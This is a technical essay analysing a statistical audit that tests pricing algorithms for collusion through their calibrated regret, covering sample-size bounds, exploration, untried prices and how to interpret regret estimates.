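The inverse-probability estimates are right on average whatever happened in earlier rounds, so Dₜ averages zero given the past. The errors behave like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The algorithm may change its probabilities after every round, as the gambler may change the stakes, but the expected error is still zero.

Azuma's inequality limits how far such winnings can drift. If the error in round t can never be larger than dₜ in either direction, then

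probability that Σₜ Dₜ ≥ s is at most exp[ −s² / (2 Σₜ dₜ²) ].

The error is largest when the algorithm draws q with its smallest probability, mₜ, because the estimator then multiplies the sale by 1/mₜ. Hartline and colleagues therefore use dₜ = p̄(1/mₜ + 1).

The proof then extends the bound from one pair of prices to the whole regret estimate, which adds up the best gain for each of the k prices. Because the sum has k terms, its error is below δ if the error for every pair is below δ/k. There are k² pairs, so by a union bound, the chance that any pair's error reaches δ/k is at most k² times the bound for one pair.

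The proof must also account for the regulator picking the cost after seeing the data. This cannot hurt an honest seller, because the most favourable cost gives an estimate no higher than the true cost would. But a colluding seller might benefit if the estimate were far too low at one particular cost, so the proof must control the error at every cost in the range. The error for a pair of prices is linear in the cost, so checking the two ends of the range is enough, which doubles the number of events to 2k². Setting 2k² times Azuma's bound equal to α and solving for δ gives the margin.

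A seller with a plausible regret of 2r or more is unlikely to pass, because the estimate is unlikely to fall below 2r − δ, and adding the margin δ brings it back to at least 2r. A seller with a true regret of at most r is likely to pass if δ is at most r/2, because the estimate is unlikely to exceed r + δ, and adding the margin then gives at most r + 2δ, which is within the limit of 2r.

If every price has a probability of at least π in every round, the margin is that small once

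T ≥ 8 ln(2k²/α) · (k p̄ / r)² · (1/π + 1)².

The required log length is therefore of order (k p̄ / (π r))² log(k/α).

Hartline and colleagues' theorem has a 2 where it should have an 8, so the correct required length is four times the stated one. The discrepancy arises because the theorem uses r where the proof in the appendix uses r/2, and the 2025 version repeats it. At the stated length, the margin is r instead of r/2, and the argument covers only a seller with zero regret.

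### The simulated market would need quadrillions of rounds

In the 2025 simulation, the highest of the 19 prices was 0.95 and the smallest posting probability was 1 in 1,900. With α at 5 percent, the margin is

δ = 19 × 0.95 × 1,901 × √(2 × 9.58 / T) ≈ 150,000 / √T.

After the simulation's million rounds, the margin is about 150. Regret in this market can't exceed 1, and the estimate can't be negative, so every seller would fail whatever it did. The margin would fall below 0.95 only once the log had 25 billion rounds.

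For r = 0.006, the margin has to be 0.003, which requires about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ rounds. At one round per second, that is 79 million years. A marketplace with a million sales per second would need 79 years, during which the seller's cost would have to stay the same. With r set to 0.0034 to guarantee that the simulated seller fails, an honest seller would need a log of about 7.8 × 10¹⁵ rounds to be sure of passing.

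Hartline and colleagues compare the simulation's estimated regret directly with a threshold of 0.006, leaving out the margin. The simulation therefore illustrates the regret estimate and its sensitivity to the assumed cost, but not the full test. They acknowledge that the sample-size bound is large, suggest using the audit in online markets with very frequent transactions, and list a better bound as an open problem.

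### Most of the margin is slack

The standard error of the estimated gain from replacing 0.60 by 0.50 is about 0.0076 after a million rounds. A margin of 150 is about 20,000 times as large. The margin has to be larger than one standard error because the test covers many prices at once, but most of the difference comes from two steps in the proof.

Azuma's inequality loosens the bound more, because it uses only the largest error possible in a round, which is about 1,800 in the simulated market. An error near that size can occur only when the algorithm draws a rare price, and each such price comes up once in 1,900 rounds on average. In all other rounds the error is tiny, and the standard deviation of the error in a single round is only 7.6.

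In general, the largest error grows as 1/π and the standard deviation as 1/√π. The published log length therefore grows as 1/π², whereas a bound based on the variance would grow roughly as 1/π. Freedman's inequality is such a bound. If the variances of the errors add up to V and no single error exceeds d, then

probability that Σₜ Dₜ ≥ s is at most exp[ −s² / (2V + 2ds/3) ].

The proof also makes the margin much wider than it needs to be by treating the k prices separately. It allows for the full error at every price simultaneously, although the seller posts only one price per round and the weights πₜ(p) add up to 1. The regulator could instead apply the inequality to each complete remapping. There are 19¹⁹ of these, but the union bound depends only on the logarithm, about 56. This would reduce the factor k in the margin to roughly √(k log k). Comparing prices in pairs is still the right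 way to compute the estimate itself.

This table shows the effect each change would have in the simulated market if the log records expected demand and the assumed cost is close to 0.1.

| How the proof bounds the error | Margin after a million rounds | Rounds needed for a margin of 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error, pairs of prices (published) | 150 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Largest error, whole remappings | 20 | 4.3 × 10¹³ |
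| Variance, pairs of prices | 0.8 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Variance, whole remappings | 0.13 | 8.0 × 10⁸ |

Together, the two changes reduce the requirement by a factor of about three million without changing the seller's algorithm or the estimate. If the log records single yes-or-no sales, the last figure rises to about 2.2 billion. If the log records expected demand and the regulator also subtracts a demand model that is within 0.05 of the truth at every price, the figure falls to about 70 million.

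These figures assume that the regulator knows the variance, but in practice it would have to estimate the variance from the log and add a little for the uncertainty. Even so, the audit's reputation for needing impossible amounts of data is mostly due to the proof. No seller will ever produce 2.5 quadrillion rounds, but a high-volume online seller might produce 70 million.

### Adding exploration to an existing algorithm

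Many good algorithms explore too little for this test. Hartline and colleagues offer a simple modification. In each round, with probability kπ, the seller draws a price uniformly from all k prices, and otherwise it posts the price its algorithm chooses. Every price then has a probability of at least π of being posted in each round.

The retrofit provably adds at most kπ to average regret when prices are scaled so that the highest is 1. The seller's own algorithm is idle in some rounds, so running it T times takes T/(1 − kπ) rounds on average.

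The proof requires the algorithm to be "blackout robust", meaning that its regret stays low if it misses a random selection of rounds. Any algorithm with vanishing regret against arbitrary demand meets this condition, since the rounds it sees are another sequence of demands. Algorithms with vanishing regret under stable random demand also meet it, as long as demand remains stable and random. But a program that treats every seventh round it sees as a Saturday would mislabel the days after its first missed round.

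The cost of exploration has to fit within the regret that the test allows. Suppose the seller may spend a fixed share b of r on exploration, so that kπ = br. Then π = br/k, and substituting this into the required log length gives

T ≈ 8 ln(2k²/α) · p̄² k⁴ / (b² r⁴).

Halving r therefore makes the required log 16 times as long, and so does doubling the number of prices, apart from a small increase in the logarithm. If r is 0.006 and exploration may account for half of it, the simulated market would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ rounds. A bound based on variance and whole remappings would make the length grow only as k²/r³, again ignoring logarithms.

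The limit of kπ on the cost is also very cautious, because it assumes that every random price loses the largest possible amount. In the simulated market, exploring in 1 percent of rounds costs 0.0007, well below the limit of 0.01. For a cost of 0.003, the seller could explore in about 4 percent of rounds. The variance bound for whole remappings would then require about 190 million rounds instead of 800 million.

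A seller would still have to post prices it knows are bad, including some below its cost. With 4 percent exploration, each of the 19 prices comes up about once in 450 rounds.

### Exploring less over time

A seller that explores at a constant rate forever also pays for it forever, so its regret never quite vanishes. Hartline and colleagues show that exploration can fade as the log grows, provided it does not fade too quickly. Their condition is that

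Σₜ (1/mₜ + 1)² grows more slowly than T² / log T.

The regulator must also let its error probability α shrink in proportion to 1/T². Under these conditions, if the seller's true regret vanishes, the estimate plus the margin vanishes too. The seller can then pass even if the regulator lowers r towards zero, as long as r falls slowly enough. If the seller's plausible regret does not vanish, neither does the estimate plus the margin, however little the seller explores.

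If the smallest probability falls as t⁻ᵃ, the sum grows as T²ᵃ⁺¹, so the condition holds when a is less than ½. For example, a seller could explore in proportion to t^(−0.4), and its exploration costs would shrink toward zero while its log remained auditable.

The 2025 follow-up has a stricter condition, that the smallest probability must fall more slowly than T^(−1/4). This seems unnecessary, because the error bound in its proof goes to zero whenever the probability falls more slowly than T^(−1/2). With a variance-based margin, exploration could decrease almost as fast as 1/t.

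### Checking the log as it grows

The test assumes that the regulator fixes T in advance and looks at the log once. In practice, a regulator would want to check every month, and Hartline and colleagues envisage a rule under which sellers must keep passing. Repeated checks make a wrong rejection more likely. If a regulator runs an ordinary 5 percent significance test after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first rejection, it will reject a true null hypothesis about 19 percent of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, a wrong rejection is eventually certain.

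Hartline and colleagues ask in their conclusion whether the audit could run continuously, without a fixed T. Their consistency proof gives a simple way to do this. If the error probability at round T is set to 0.6α/T², the probabilities for all rounds add up to less than α. The margin then holds at every round simultaneously, so the regulator can check the result at any time. In the simulated market, this makes the required log about nine times as long.

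Statisticians have developed a more efficient method called a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each round, built so that every interval contains the true value with a joint probability of, say, 95 percent. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs them for off-policy evaluation using imaginary bets. For each candidate value v, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the inverse-probability estimates will average more than v. If v is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The regulator can therefore discard v as soon as the gambler reaches 20 dollars. The intervals were narrow in experiments, but the paper had no theoretical results on their width.

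Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extended this approach to logs from algorithms that keep learning. A pricing audit also needs bounds for averages that change over time, and the original bets fail in that case. In one of their simulations, the value changed abruptly after 1,000 rounds and the true average ended up outside the betting interval. They also proved bounds, using a different method, that track the average correctly however the value changes.

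The width of these intervals depends on the variance observed in the log, not on the largest possible weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a drug trial in which most patients have a 1 in 5 chance of receiving the new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Most weights are then 5, but a bound based on the largest weight would treat every weight as if it could be 1,000. The margin in the pricing audit is less extreme because it uses each round's own smallest probability, but it sums the squared inverses of these probabilities. If the smallest probability were 1 in 1,000 in 1 percent of rounds and 1 in 5 in the rest, that 1 percent would account for more than 99 percent of the sum.

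In the million-round log, seller 1 would have sold 0.439 at a price of 0.50. If the estimate happened to be exactly right, these would be the limits on that quantity, each with a 5 percent chance of error:

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit | Valid at every round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azuma's inequality | none above 0 | none below 1 | no |
| Ordinary bell-curve limits | 0.41 | 0.47 | no |
| Confidence sequence with a simple formula | 0.35 | 0.55 | yes |

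Allowing the log to be checked at any time makes the limits about three times as wide as the ordinary ones. They are still too wide to detect a regret of 0.0061. For this one price, the upper limit on profit would come within 0.003 of the estimate after about 230 million rounds.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume that the seller's past actions do not affect later outcomes. Rivals who react to a seller's prices violate this assumption. They note that their intervals remain valid in that case but describe only what another choice would have earned in each round given the actual history. That is enough for calibrated regret, which makes the same comparison because it holds the rivals' prices fixed, but it would be a serious limitation for most other uses.

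The method also applies to the difference in earnings between two decision rules, such as a remapping and the seller's own pricing. The regulator would still have to account for all the remappings and both ends of the cost range. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses these confidence sequences for a similar task, finding the best of several decision rules at any stopping time.

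Continuous checking would also allow a third verdict. The regulator could pass a seller once the upper limit on its regret falls to 2r, fail it once the lower limit on its plausible regret rises above r, and otherwise tell it to keep logging. An honest seller with a short log would then wait instead of failing. The regulator would need to set a deadline or require a minimum rate of exploration to stop a colluding seller from keeping its log uninformative forever.

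A test of the whole log also takes longer to detect a change in behaviour as the log grows. Suppose r is 0.003, and a seller competes honestly for a million rounds with a regret of 0.0007 from exploration. It then moves to the collusive price, and its regret rises to 0.0068. Its average regret over the whole log will not reach 0.006 until it has colluded for another 6.6 million rounds. The regulator can prevent this by starting a new log at regular intervals, but each log must then be long enough for a verdict on its own.

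## Prices that were never tried and probabilities that were never recorded

If an algorithm has zero probability of posting a price of 0.50, the inverse-probability estimator gives an estimate of zero sales at that price. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate is too low by exactly what the untried options would have earned. This error is a bias, so a longer log or variance reduction cannot remove it.

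In an audit, this bias favours sellers that experiment least. If seller 1 posts 0.60 in every round, the estimated revenue from every other price is zero, and so is the seller's estimated regret. Such a seller would still fail the 2024 audit, because even one posting probability of zero makes the audit's error margin infinite.

### Why sellers skip prices

A test that failed every seller with an untried price would fail many honest ones. Hartline and colleagues point out that a seller may know that a price is bad, may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, or may avoid the number 13. Bahamou, Besbes and Mouchtaki give commercial reasons for using few prices in *Fast Revenue Maximization* (2024). Customers may find frequent price changes unfair or delay buying in the hope of a discount, and the firm has to coordinate every change across its sales channels. According to *Optimal Pricing with a Single Point*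 (2021), a firm's recent sales data may contain only one price.

A firm evaluating one proposed change needs data only on the prices involved, but a regulator needs data on many more because any price on the grid might be the best replacement.

The regulator could limit the comparison to prices the seller tried. Sachdeva and colleagues consider a similar restriction for companies that want to learn a better decision rule from old data, where it is a reasonable precaution. In an audit, it would let a seller avoid detection by never trying the competitive price. For example, a seller that only ever posted 0.60 would have no regret by definition.

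### Identical logs with different regrets

Hartline and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate regret from every possible log. Suppose a seller posts 0.90 in every round and never tries 0.95, the highest price on the grid. If every buyer will pay 0.90 but none will pay 0.95, the seller's regret is zero. If every buyer will pay 0.95, its regret is 0.05. The seller sells one unit per round in both cases, so the logs are identical, and any estimate is wrong by at least 0.025 in one of the cases, however long the log is.

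The seller in the first market is pricing perfectly, but this can't be proved from its log. Hartline and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound on regret instead of an estimate of it. They require one-sided consistency: as the log grows, the bound must become very unlikely to fall short of the true regret by any given amount, whatever demand was. A test that uses such a bound is safe, in that missing data cannot let a seller with high regret pass. The bound may be too high, which fits their view that the seller has to supply the evidence.

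Two sequences of demand functions are indistinguishable if, in every round, they agree at every price that had some chance of being posted. The pessimistic regret is the highest calibrated regret among sequences indistinguishable from the true one.

Any safe test must estimate the seller's regret to be at least the highest regret under any demand sequence that would have produced the same log. If the sequence with the highest regret were the true demand, a safe estimate would have to be at least that high. The test computes its estimate from the log, so the estimate must be the same whichever of these sequences is the true one.

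### Filling the gaps with the highest possible demand

Because demand never rises with price, we can find the pessimistic regret without searching through infinitely many demand functions. At an untried price, the seller would have sold no more than it did at any lower price it tried. The nearest of those lower prices gives the tightest limit. If the seller tried no lower price, the limit is 1, meaning that every buyer buys.

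The refined audit fills each gap with this limit:

- If the seller could have posted the price in that round, the audit uses the inverse-probability estimate as before.
- If not, it uses the estimate for the nearest lower price that the seller could have posted.
- If there is no such price, it sets demand to 1.

The filled-in demand still never rises with price, so it is one of the possibilities that the log leaves open. It gives every replacement price above cost the highest profit it could have earned. It doesn't change what the seller actually earned, because the seller never posted the prices that were filled in. (At a price below cost, higher sales would mean a larger loss, but such a price is never the best replacement if the grid also has one at or above cost.)

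The regulator then looks for the most favourable cost and adds an error margin, as in the original audit. The margin now depends on the smallest probability among the prices the seller tried, so a price with zero probability no longer makes the margin infinite.

Hartline and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, this estimate also becomes very unlikely to exceed the pessimistic regret by any given amount. No safe estimate can be lower in the long run, so they conclude that their audit is at least as permissive as any other that reliably fails sellers whose regret does not vanish. The result is about the long run, so an audit with a smaller margin could still pass honest sellers sooner. It also assumes that the regulator knows nothing about demand except that it never rises with price.

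### Which prices a seller can leave out

In the running example, seller 2 stays at 0.65 and seller 1, with a cost of 0.1, normally posts 0.60. Ignoring losses from exploration, seller 1's pessimistic regret depends on which prices it never tries:

| Prices never tried | Best replacement for 0.60 after filling the gaps | Pessimistic regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
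| 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.50 only | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.119 |
| Everything except 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.281 |

If the seller skips only the price 0.50, the estimated regret more than quadruples. The regulator estimates demand at 0.50 from sales at 0.45, which gives 0.489 instead of the true 0.439. The profit at 0.50 then appears to be 0.1955, compared with the 0.1694 that the seller earned.

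The seller loses nothing by skipping every price up to 0.25, because even if every buyer bought at 0.25, it would earn only 0.15 per round, less than it could earn at 0.50. At 0.30 it could earn up to 0.20, so it has to try either that price or one a little below it.

A seller that only posts 0.60 has a pessimistic regret of 0.281, because the whole market might have bought at 0.55. Those extra sales are worth less at a higher assumed cost, but the regret never falls below about 0.119, because the same buyers might have paid 0.95. Charging them 0.35 more would have raised profit by 0.35 × 0.339 whatever the cost. A seller that skips only 0.50 has no pessimistic regret at an assumed cost of 0.28, so a regulator that allows costs that high could still pass it.

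An honest seller that never experiments does no better. If seller 1 posts 0.50, the best price on the grid, in every round, its pessimistic regret is 0.197, and no assumed cost reduces it.

For a seller that tries p but not a higher price q, the filled-in profit at q is

(q − c) x(p) = (p − c) x(p) + (q − p) x(p).

If the seller never tried q, then q can therefore look better than p by at most the gap between the two prices times the quantity sold at p. For a shop that posts 2.99 but never 3.00, that is only one cent per unit sold at 2.99. The possible overstatement is large when there is a wide gap just above a price that sells well. A seller can safely skip very high prices if it has tried one at which few people buy.

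In this market, seller 1 needs to try only eight of the 19 prices: 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75. If it divided its 1 percent of exploration among these eight, it would explore each one about once in 800 rounds instead of once in 1,900. The standard error of the estimated profit at 0.50 after a million rounds would fall from 0.0076 to 0.0050. For a competitive seller posting 0.50, the cost of exploration would fall from 0.0007 to 0.0002 per round. The seller would have to work out this list from its own sales and revise it when its rival's price changed.

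The seller must also try these prices in the right rounds, because the audit fills gaps separately for each round. In the five-round log, seller 1 posted 0.60 on ordinary days and 0.45 on the days of its rival's sale. If it chose these prices without randomising, the audit cannot use the sales at 0.45 to estimate demand at 0.45 on an ordinary day. The seller's pessimistic regret is then about 0.244, although its true regret is 0.0037.

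If a price lacks support in only a small share of rounds, pessimistic regret rises by a correspondingly small amount. For example, if seller 1 had no chance of posting 0.50 in a tenth of the rounds, its pessimistic regret would rise from 0.006 to 0.008. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) find the same pattern in medical data. The width of their bounds is proportional to the share of patients who had no real chance of receiving one of the treatments.

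They also treat very small probabilities as zero, which widens the bound but makes the estimate less noisy. A pricing regulator could do the same for some prices. Ignoring the rare trials of prices from 0.05 to 0.25 would remove noise without adding to the regret, but ignoring the trials of 0.50 would add 0.020 to the regret, far more than it would reduce the standard error.

Hartline and colleagues also allow sellers to choose their own price levels, but the regulator then adds the widest gap between neighbouring levels to the estimated regret. Steps of 0.05 would add 0.05, which exceeds the pass limit of 0.012 when the target regret level is 0.006. To pass, the seller would need steps smaller than 0.012, which means more than 80 price levels.

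### Logs without probabilities

Many sellers can't supply their posting probabilities, or don't want to reveal them. The regulator could instead estimate them by counting how often each price appears in a window of rounds. If a seller posted a price of 0.50 in 30 of the 1,000 rounds around round t, the regulator would use 3 percent as the probability of that price in round t.

This works if the algorithm changes slowly. Let ε be the most that the probability of any price can change from one round to the next. Over a window of L rounds, the probabilities may drift by up to Lε. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√L, so a longer window reduces one error but increases the other. Hartline and colleagues choose the length at which the two are equal and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated probability in a log of T rounds and k prices is within

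[4ε ln(2Tk/δ)]^(1/3)

of the true one. (Here δ is the chance of error, not the audit's margin.)

Because of the cube root, the error bound falls only tenfold when the algorithm changes a thousand times more slowly. With a million rounds, 19 prices and a 5 percent chance of error, the bound is 0.043 if probabilities change by at most one in a million per round, and 0.0043 if they change by at most one in a billion. Both figures are larger than the probabilities that matter most in the simulated market, which are only about 0.0005 and which the estimator divides by. However, the bound greatly overstates the likely error for such rare prices. A window of 190,000 rounds would contain about 100 postings of such a price, enough to estimate a steady probability to within roughly 10 percent.

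Hartline and colleagues use this bound to prove that the audit can work without recorded probabilities, given a larger margin and a long enough log. The result is only a proof of principle, because with the simulated market's exploration rate and a target regret level of 0.006, their formula requires about 7 × 10⁶⁶ rounds, even if no probability changes by more than 1/T per round.

Some standard algorithms change their probabilities slowly enough to qualify. Under multiplicative weights, a close relative of exponential weights, no probability can change in one round by more than the learning rate, which the seller can set as low as it likes. The Q-learning programs in the 2025 simulation do not qualify, because a price's probability jumps by 0.99 in a single round when it becomes the highest-scoring price.

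The regulator therefore has to know whether the algorithm changes slowly, and Hartline and colleagues leave open how to test this from data. Prices and sales alone won't always be enough. Suppose seller 2 holds its sale on two days in five, chosen at random. Seller 1 always posts 0.40 on sale days, selling 0.36, and 0.60 on ordinary days, selling 0.339. In another market, demand is the same every day, and seller 1 picks 0.40 with a constant probability of 40 percent and 0.60 otherwise. If it sells the same quantities at these prices, its logs will look just like those from the first market.

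In the second market, the seller would gain 0.061 by replacing 0.40 with 0.60 on each day that it posted 0.40. In the first, it would lose 0.008, because seller 1 was right to cut its price during the sale. Frequencies are therefore a good substitute for probabilities only in the second market. To tell the two markets apart, the regulator would need more information, such as the rival's prices or proof of how the program works.

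Internet companies faced the same problem earlier with advertising logs. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) showed that how often each choice appears in the log can stand in for its probability, even if the logging system never randomised. If a system showed one advertisement all Monday and another all Tuesday, the analyst can treat the log as though the system had chosen one at random for each visitor, provided that the visitors on both days came from the same population. The method also assumes that the system's choices did not depend on the data used for the evaluation. That assumption fails for a pricing algorithm that learns from its sales, and the assumption of a common population fails when rivals change their prices.

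### Sellers that follow a fixed rule

A seller may set prices by a fixed rule and never randomise. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) evaluates such rules by comparing cases close to a boundary between two decisions. Suppose a hotel charges 0.60 when fewer than 50 rooms are free and 0.50 otherwise. Nights with 49 and 51 free rooms are nearly alike, so comparing them shows the effect of the price. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

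Narita and colleagues applied the method to Mercari, which runs online marketplaces in Japan and the United States and used a fixed rule to decide which customers received a coupon. They predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

The comparison shows the effect of the price only near the boundary. One way to extend it to all customers is to assume that the average difference in reward between any two actions is the same for everyone. A regulator would be unlikely to accept this for prices, because the gain from cutting a price depends on what the rival is charging. The regulator would also have to know the seller's rule and be able to run it, which the pricing audit was designed to avoid.

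The method could still provide evidence about a seller whose rule is known. If the hotel is pricing competitively, both prices should earn about the same at the boundary, since that is where switching becomes worthwhile. If the lower price, 0.50, earns clearly more there, the hotel is switching to its high price too soon.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness in users' behaviour. A website may always show products in the same order, but users click on different ones, so the log contains some information about every product shown. The method replaces the probability of showing a ranking with the probability that a user clicks on a product. This method has no obvious counterpart in this market, because each buyer sees only one of the seller's possible prices.

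### Using smoothness to narrow the bounds

Firms face the same missing data when they set prices. Bian, Wang and Qi (2024), in *A Tale of Two Cities*, also bound sales at untried prices using the fact that demand never rises with price. They tested their method on airline tickets. Their pessimistic rule for choosing a price maximises worst-case revenue, and their opportunistic rule minimises the firm's largest possible regret.

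The two rules lead to different prices when applied to profit in the running example with 0.50 untried. The profit at 0.50 could be anything from 0.1555 to 0.1955, while 0.55 is known to earn 0.1749. Under the pessimistic rule, the firm chooses 0.55. Under the opportunistic rule, it chooses 0.50, because it could lose at most 0.0194 by doing so, compared with 0.0206 by choosing 0.55. The audit assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as possible, and a pessimistic firm assumes the opposite.

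The regulator could narrow the bounds by assuming that demand changes gradually with price. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) develops this approach by assuming that the expected outcome is Lipschitz, meaning that it can't change faster than some rate L. In that paper, the expected outcome varies smoothly with the characteristics of each case, such as a patient's age, but the same idea works for prices. If the seller sold 0.389 at a price of 0.55, it would have sold at most 0.389 + 0.05L at 0.50.

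The regulator can then use whichever limit is lower, this one or the sales at 0.45. The result for a seller that skips only 0.50 depends heavily on L:

| Assumed limit on the rate (L) | Highest possible demand at 0.50 | Pessimistic regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 0.464 | 0.016 |
| 2 or more | 0.489 | 0.026 |

At L = 1, the bound equals the true demand, because demand in this market falls by exactly 0.05 for each 0.05 step below the rival's price. At L = 2, the assumption no longer helps. The log rules out any L below 1, because sales fall by 0.10 between prices of 0.45 and 0.55, but it can't be used to confirm that demand at 0.50 follows the same pattern.

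Khan and colleagues found that data can refute a value of L but not confirm it. They turned a yeast classification dataset into an evaluation problem in which the logging rule never chose certain actions. Almost every sample of 2,000 observations contradicted L = 1. L = 2 was consistent with every sample of up to 4,000 observations but with only about 11 percent of samples of 10,000, so a regulator that settled on L = 2 after 4,000 observations would have been wrong.

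Their method gives bounds but no confidence intervals. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) provide intervals in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* for interventions that shift everyone's treatment, such as reducing every exposure to a chemical by a fixed percentage. Cutting every price by 10 percent is an intervention of the same kind. Where a treatment value has too little data, they bound its outcome using the nearest value with enough. In simulations, their intervals contained the true value at least as often as intended, while intervals from a standard method that ignored the gaps did not. They assume independent observations, so their intervals would need further work before a regulator could apply them to a learning algorithm.

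Assuming that demand is smooth helps less when a seller only ever posts 0.60. With L = 1, the seller's pessimistic regret falls from 0.281 to 0.119, because the regulator no longer has to suppose that the whole market would have bought at 0.55. A stricter smoothness assumption can't lower it further, because demand could still be flat from 0.60 to 0.95. The seller still has to try some higher prices to show that it would have lost customers by charging more.

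The assumption is also least reliable when two sellers' goods are nearly identical, which is when price cuts matter most. Most buyers then choose the cheaper one, so a seller's demand can jump as soon as it undercuts its rival. An estimate that assumes a limit on how fast demand can change would miss the profit the seller gave up by not undercutting.

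## What a low or high regret estimate shows about collusion

Even if the regulator knew a seller's regret exactly, with no sampling error, untried prices or doubt about cost, it would still have to interpret the number. Regret measures the profit a seller gave up, but a competition authority cares about what buyers lost and who was responsible. Buyers can lose a lot even when a seller's regret is low, and a seller can have high regret without colluding.

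### Small regret, large harm

At the collusive prices of 0.60 and 0.65, seller 1 charges 20 percent more than its competitive price, but its regret is only 3.6 percent of its profit because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. As long as seller 1 is the cheaper of the two, pricing d away from its best reply lowers its profit by d² per round, so a small overcharge costs it almost nothing. Buyers lose much more, since they pay the higher prices on everything they still buy. Their surplus, the value they get beyond the price they pay, averages 0.191 per round at competitive prices.

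| Prices of sellers 1 and 2 | Seller 1's regret | Share of its profit | Change in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.55 | 0.0099 | 6.6% | +0.045 |
| 0.50 and 0.55 (competitive) | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.55 and 0.60 | 0.0015 | 0.9% | −0.035 |
| 0.60 and 0.65 (collusive) | 0.0061 | 3.6% | −0.067 |

Under full collusion, buyers lose 35 percent of their surplus, which is about 11 times seller 1's regret. If the sellers raise their prices only half as far, buyers lose about half as much, but seller 1's regret falls to a quarter of its level under full collusion. With exploration included, its regret would then be about 0.0022, so the regulator would have to set the target regret level at 0.0011 to be sure of failing it. That target is only 0.0004 above the 0.0007 that an honest seller already loses to exploration.

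When seller 1 charges 0.40, it has more regret than the colluding seller, even though buyers benefit from the low price. The regulator could avoid penalizing such sellers by counting only the regret from replacing a price with a lower one. But that rule would also clear a seller that charges low prices for a while to get a best-in-hindsight learner to charge more later, because all of that seller's regret comes from its low prices.

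A given level of regret also means different things in different markets. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to supply, and both charge the monopoly price. Each serves half the buyers and could nearly double its profit by slightly undercutting the other, so its regret is almost 100 percent of its profit, which even a crude test would detect. Hartline and colleagues designed their audit to work without a model of demand, but a regulator can't choose a sensible threshold without some idea of how readily buyers switch sellers.

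### Sellers that fail without colluding

A seller that prices badly without colluding will also have high regret. Hartline and colleagues would still have it fail the test because, they argue, good algorithms are easy to obtain.

The existence of good algorithms doesn't show that the pricing software that firms buy is good enough. The theorems that Hartline and colleagues cite show only that calibrated regret will vanish eventually, and a threshold of 3 or 4 percent of profit is hard to meet. Human bidders in the laboratory auctions described earlier often lost far more than that, though commercial pricing software may do better.

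Some of the best-known examples of algorithmic collusion may be cases of poor optimisation. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) review research that attributes high prices under Q-learning to too little exploration. In their own simulations, programs with no memory of the rival's price reached high prices only if both programs often updated at the same time. The same software might therefore fail an audit in one market and pass in another, depending on when its rival changes prices.

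Buyers pay too much in either case, so a failed audit is a reasonable ground for ordering a seller to change its software, but a weak one for imposing the penalties that cartels face.

The defence does not work for a seller with good reasons to look beyond the current round. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) gives the examples of a firm that prices low to gain experience and market share, and a firm with a backlog that prices high because each new order makes later ones more expensive to fill. Neither firm is trying to maximise its profit in the current round, so a better algorithm would not reduce its measured regret.

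In the simplest case, these future effects work like a higher or lower cost. If a regulator widens the range of allowed costs to account for them, colluding sellers can pass the test more easily, as in the Q-learning simulation.

### Near-monopoly prices with one honest seller

If every seller has low regret, prices must be close to a correlated equilibrium. Low regret for only one seller does not guarantee this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) studies two sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to supply. The cheaper seller gets every buyer. Buyers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. Competition would push the price almost to zero.

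One seller, the learner, uses any algorithm with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, which includes every algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret. The other seller, the optimiser, then looks for the pricing rule that earns the most against the learner. For this, the optimiser only needs to draw its prices from a fixed probability distribution.

If prices are continuous, we can work out the best lottery by hand. The optimiser never charges less than 1/e, or about 0.37. For any price q between 0.37 and 1, it charges more than q with probability 0.37/q, and it charges exactly 1 in 37 percent of rounds. If the learner posts q, it wins with probability 0.37/q, so every price in this range earns it 0.37 on average. The optimiser can break this tie with a tiny adjustment, so that the learner earns slightly more from a price just below 1 than from any other. The optimiser then undercuts the learner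 in 63 percent of rounds and also earns an average of 0.37 per round, so buyers pay 0.74 on average.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically that the average price was nearly the same for grids of up to 200 prices. The bounds they prove are much lower, guaranteeing only about 0.01 per round to an optimiser that picks its price uniformly at random.

They also prove that the learner shares in the gains. If the optimiser earns c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. If the learner had always charged c/2, it would have won at least half of those rounds and earned at least c²/8 per round on average. Since the learner has no regret, it must have earned at least that much, apart from an amount that vanishes over time, so it has little reason to replace its algorithm.

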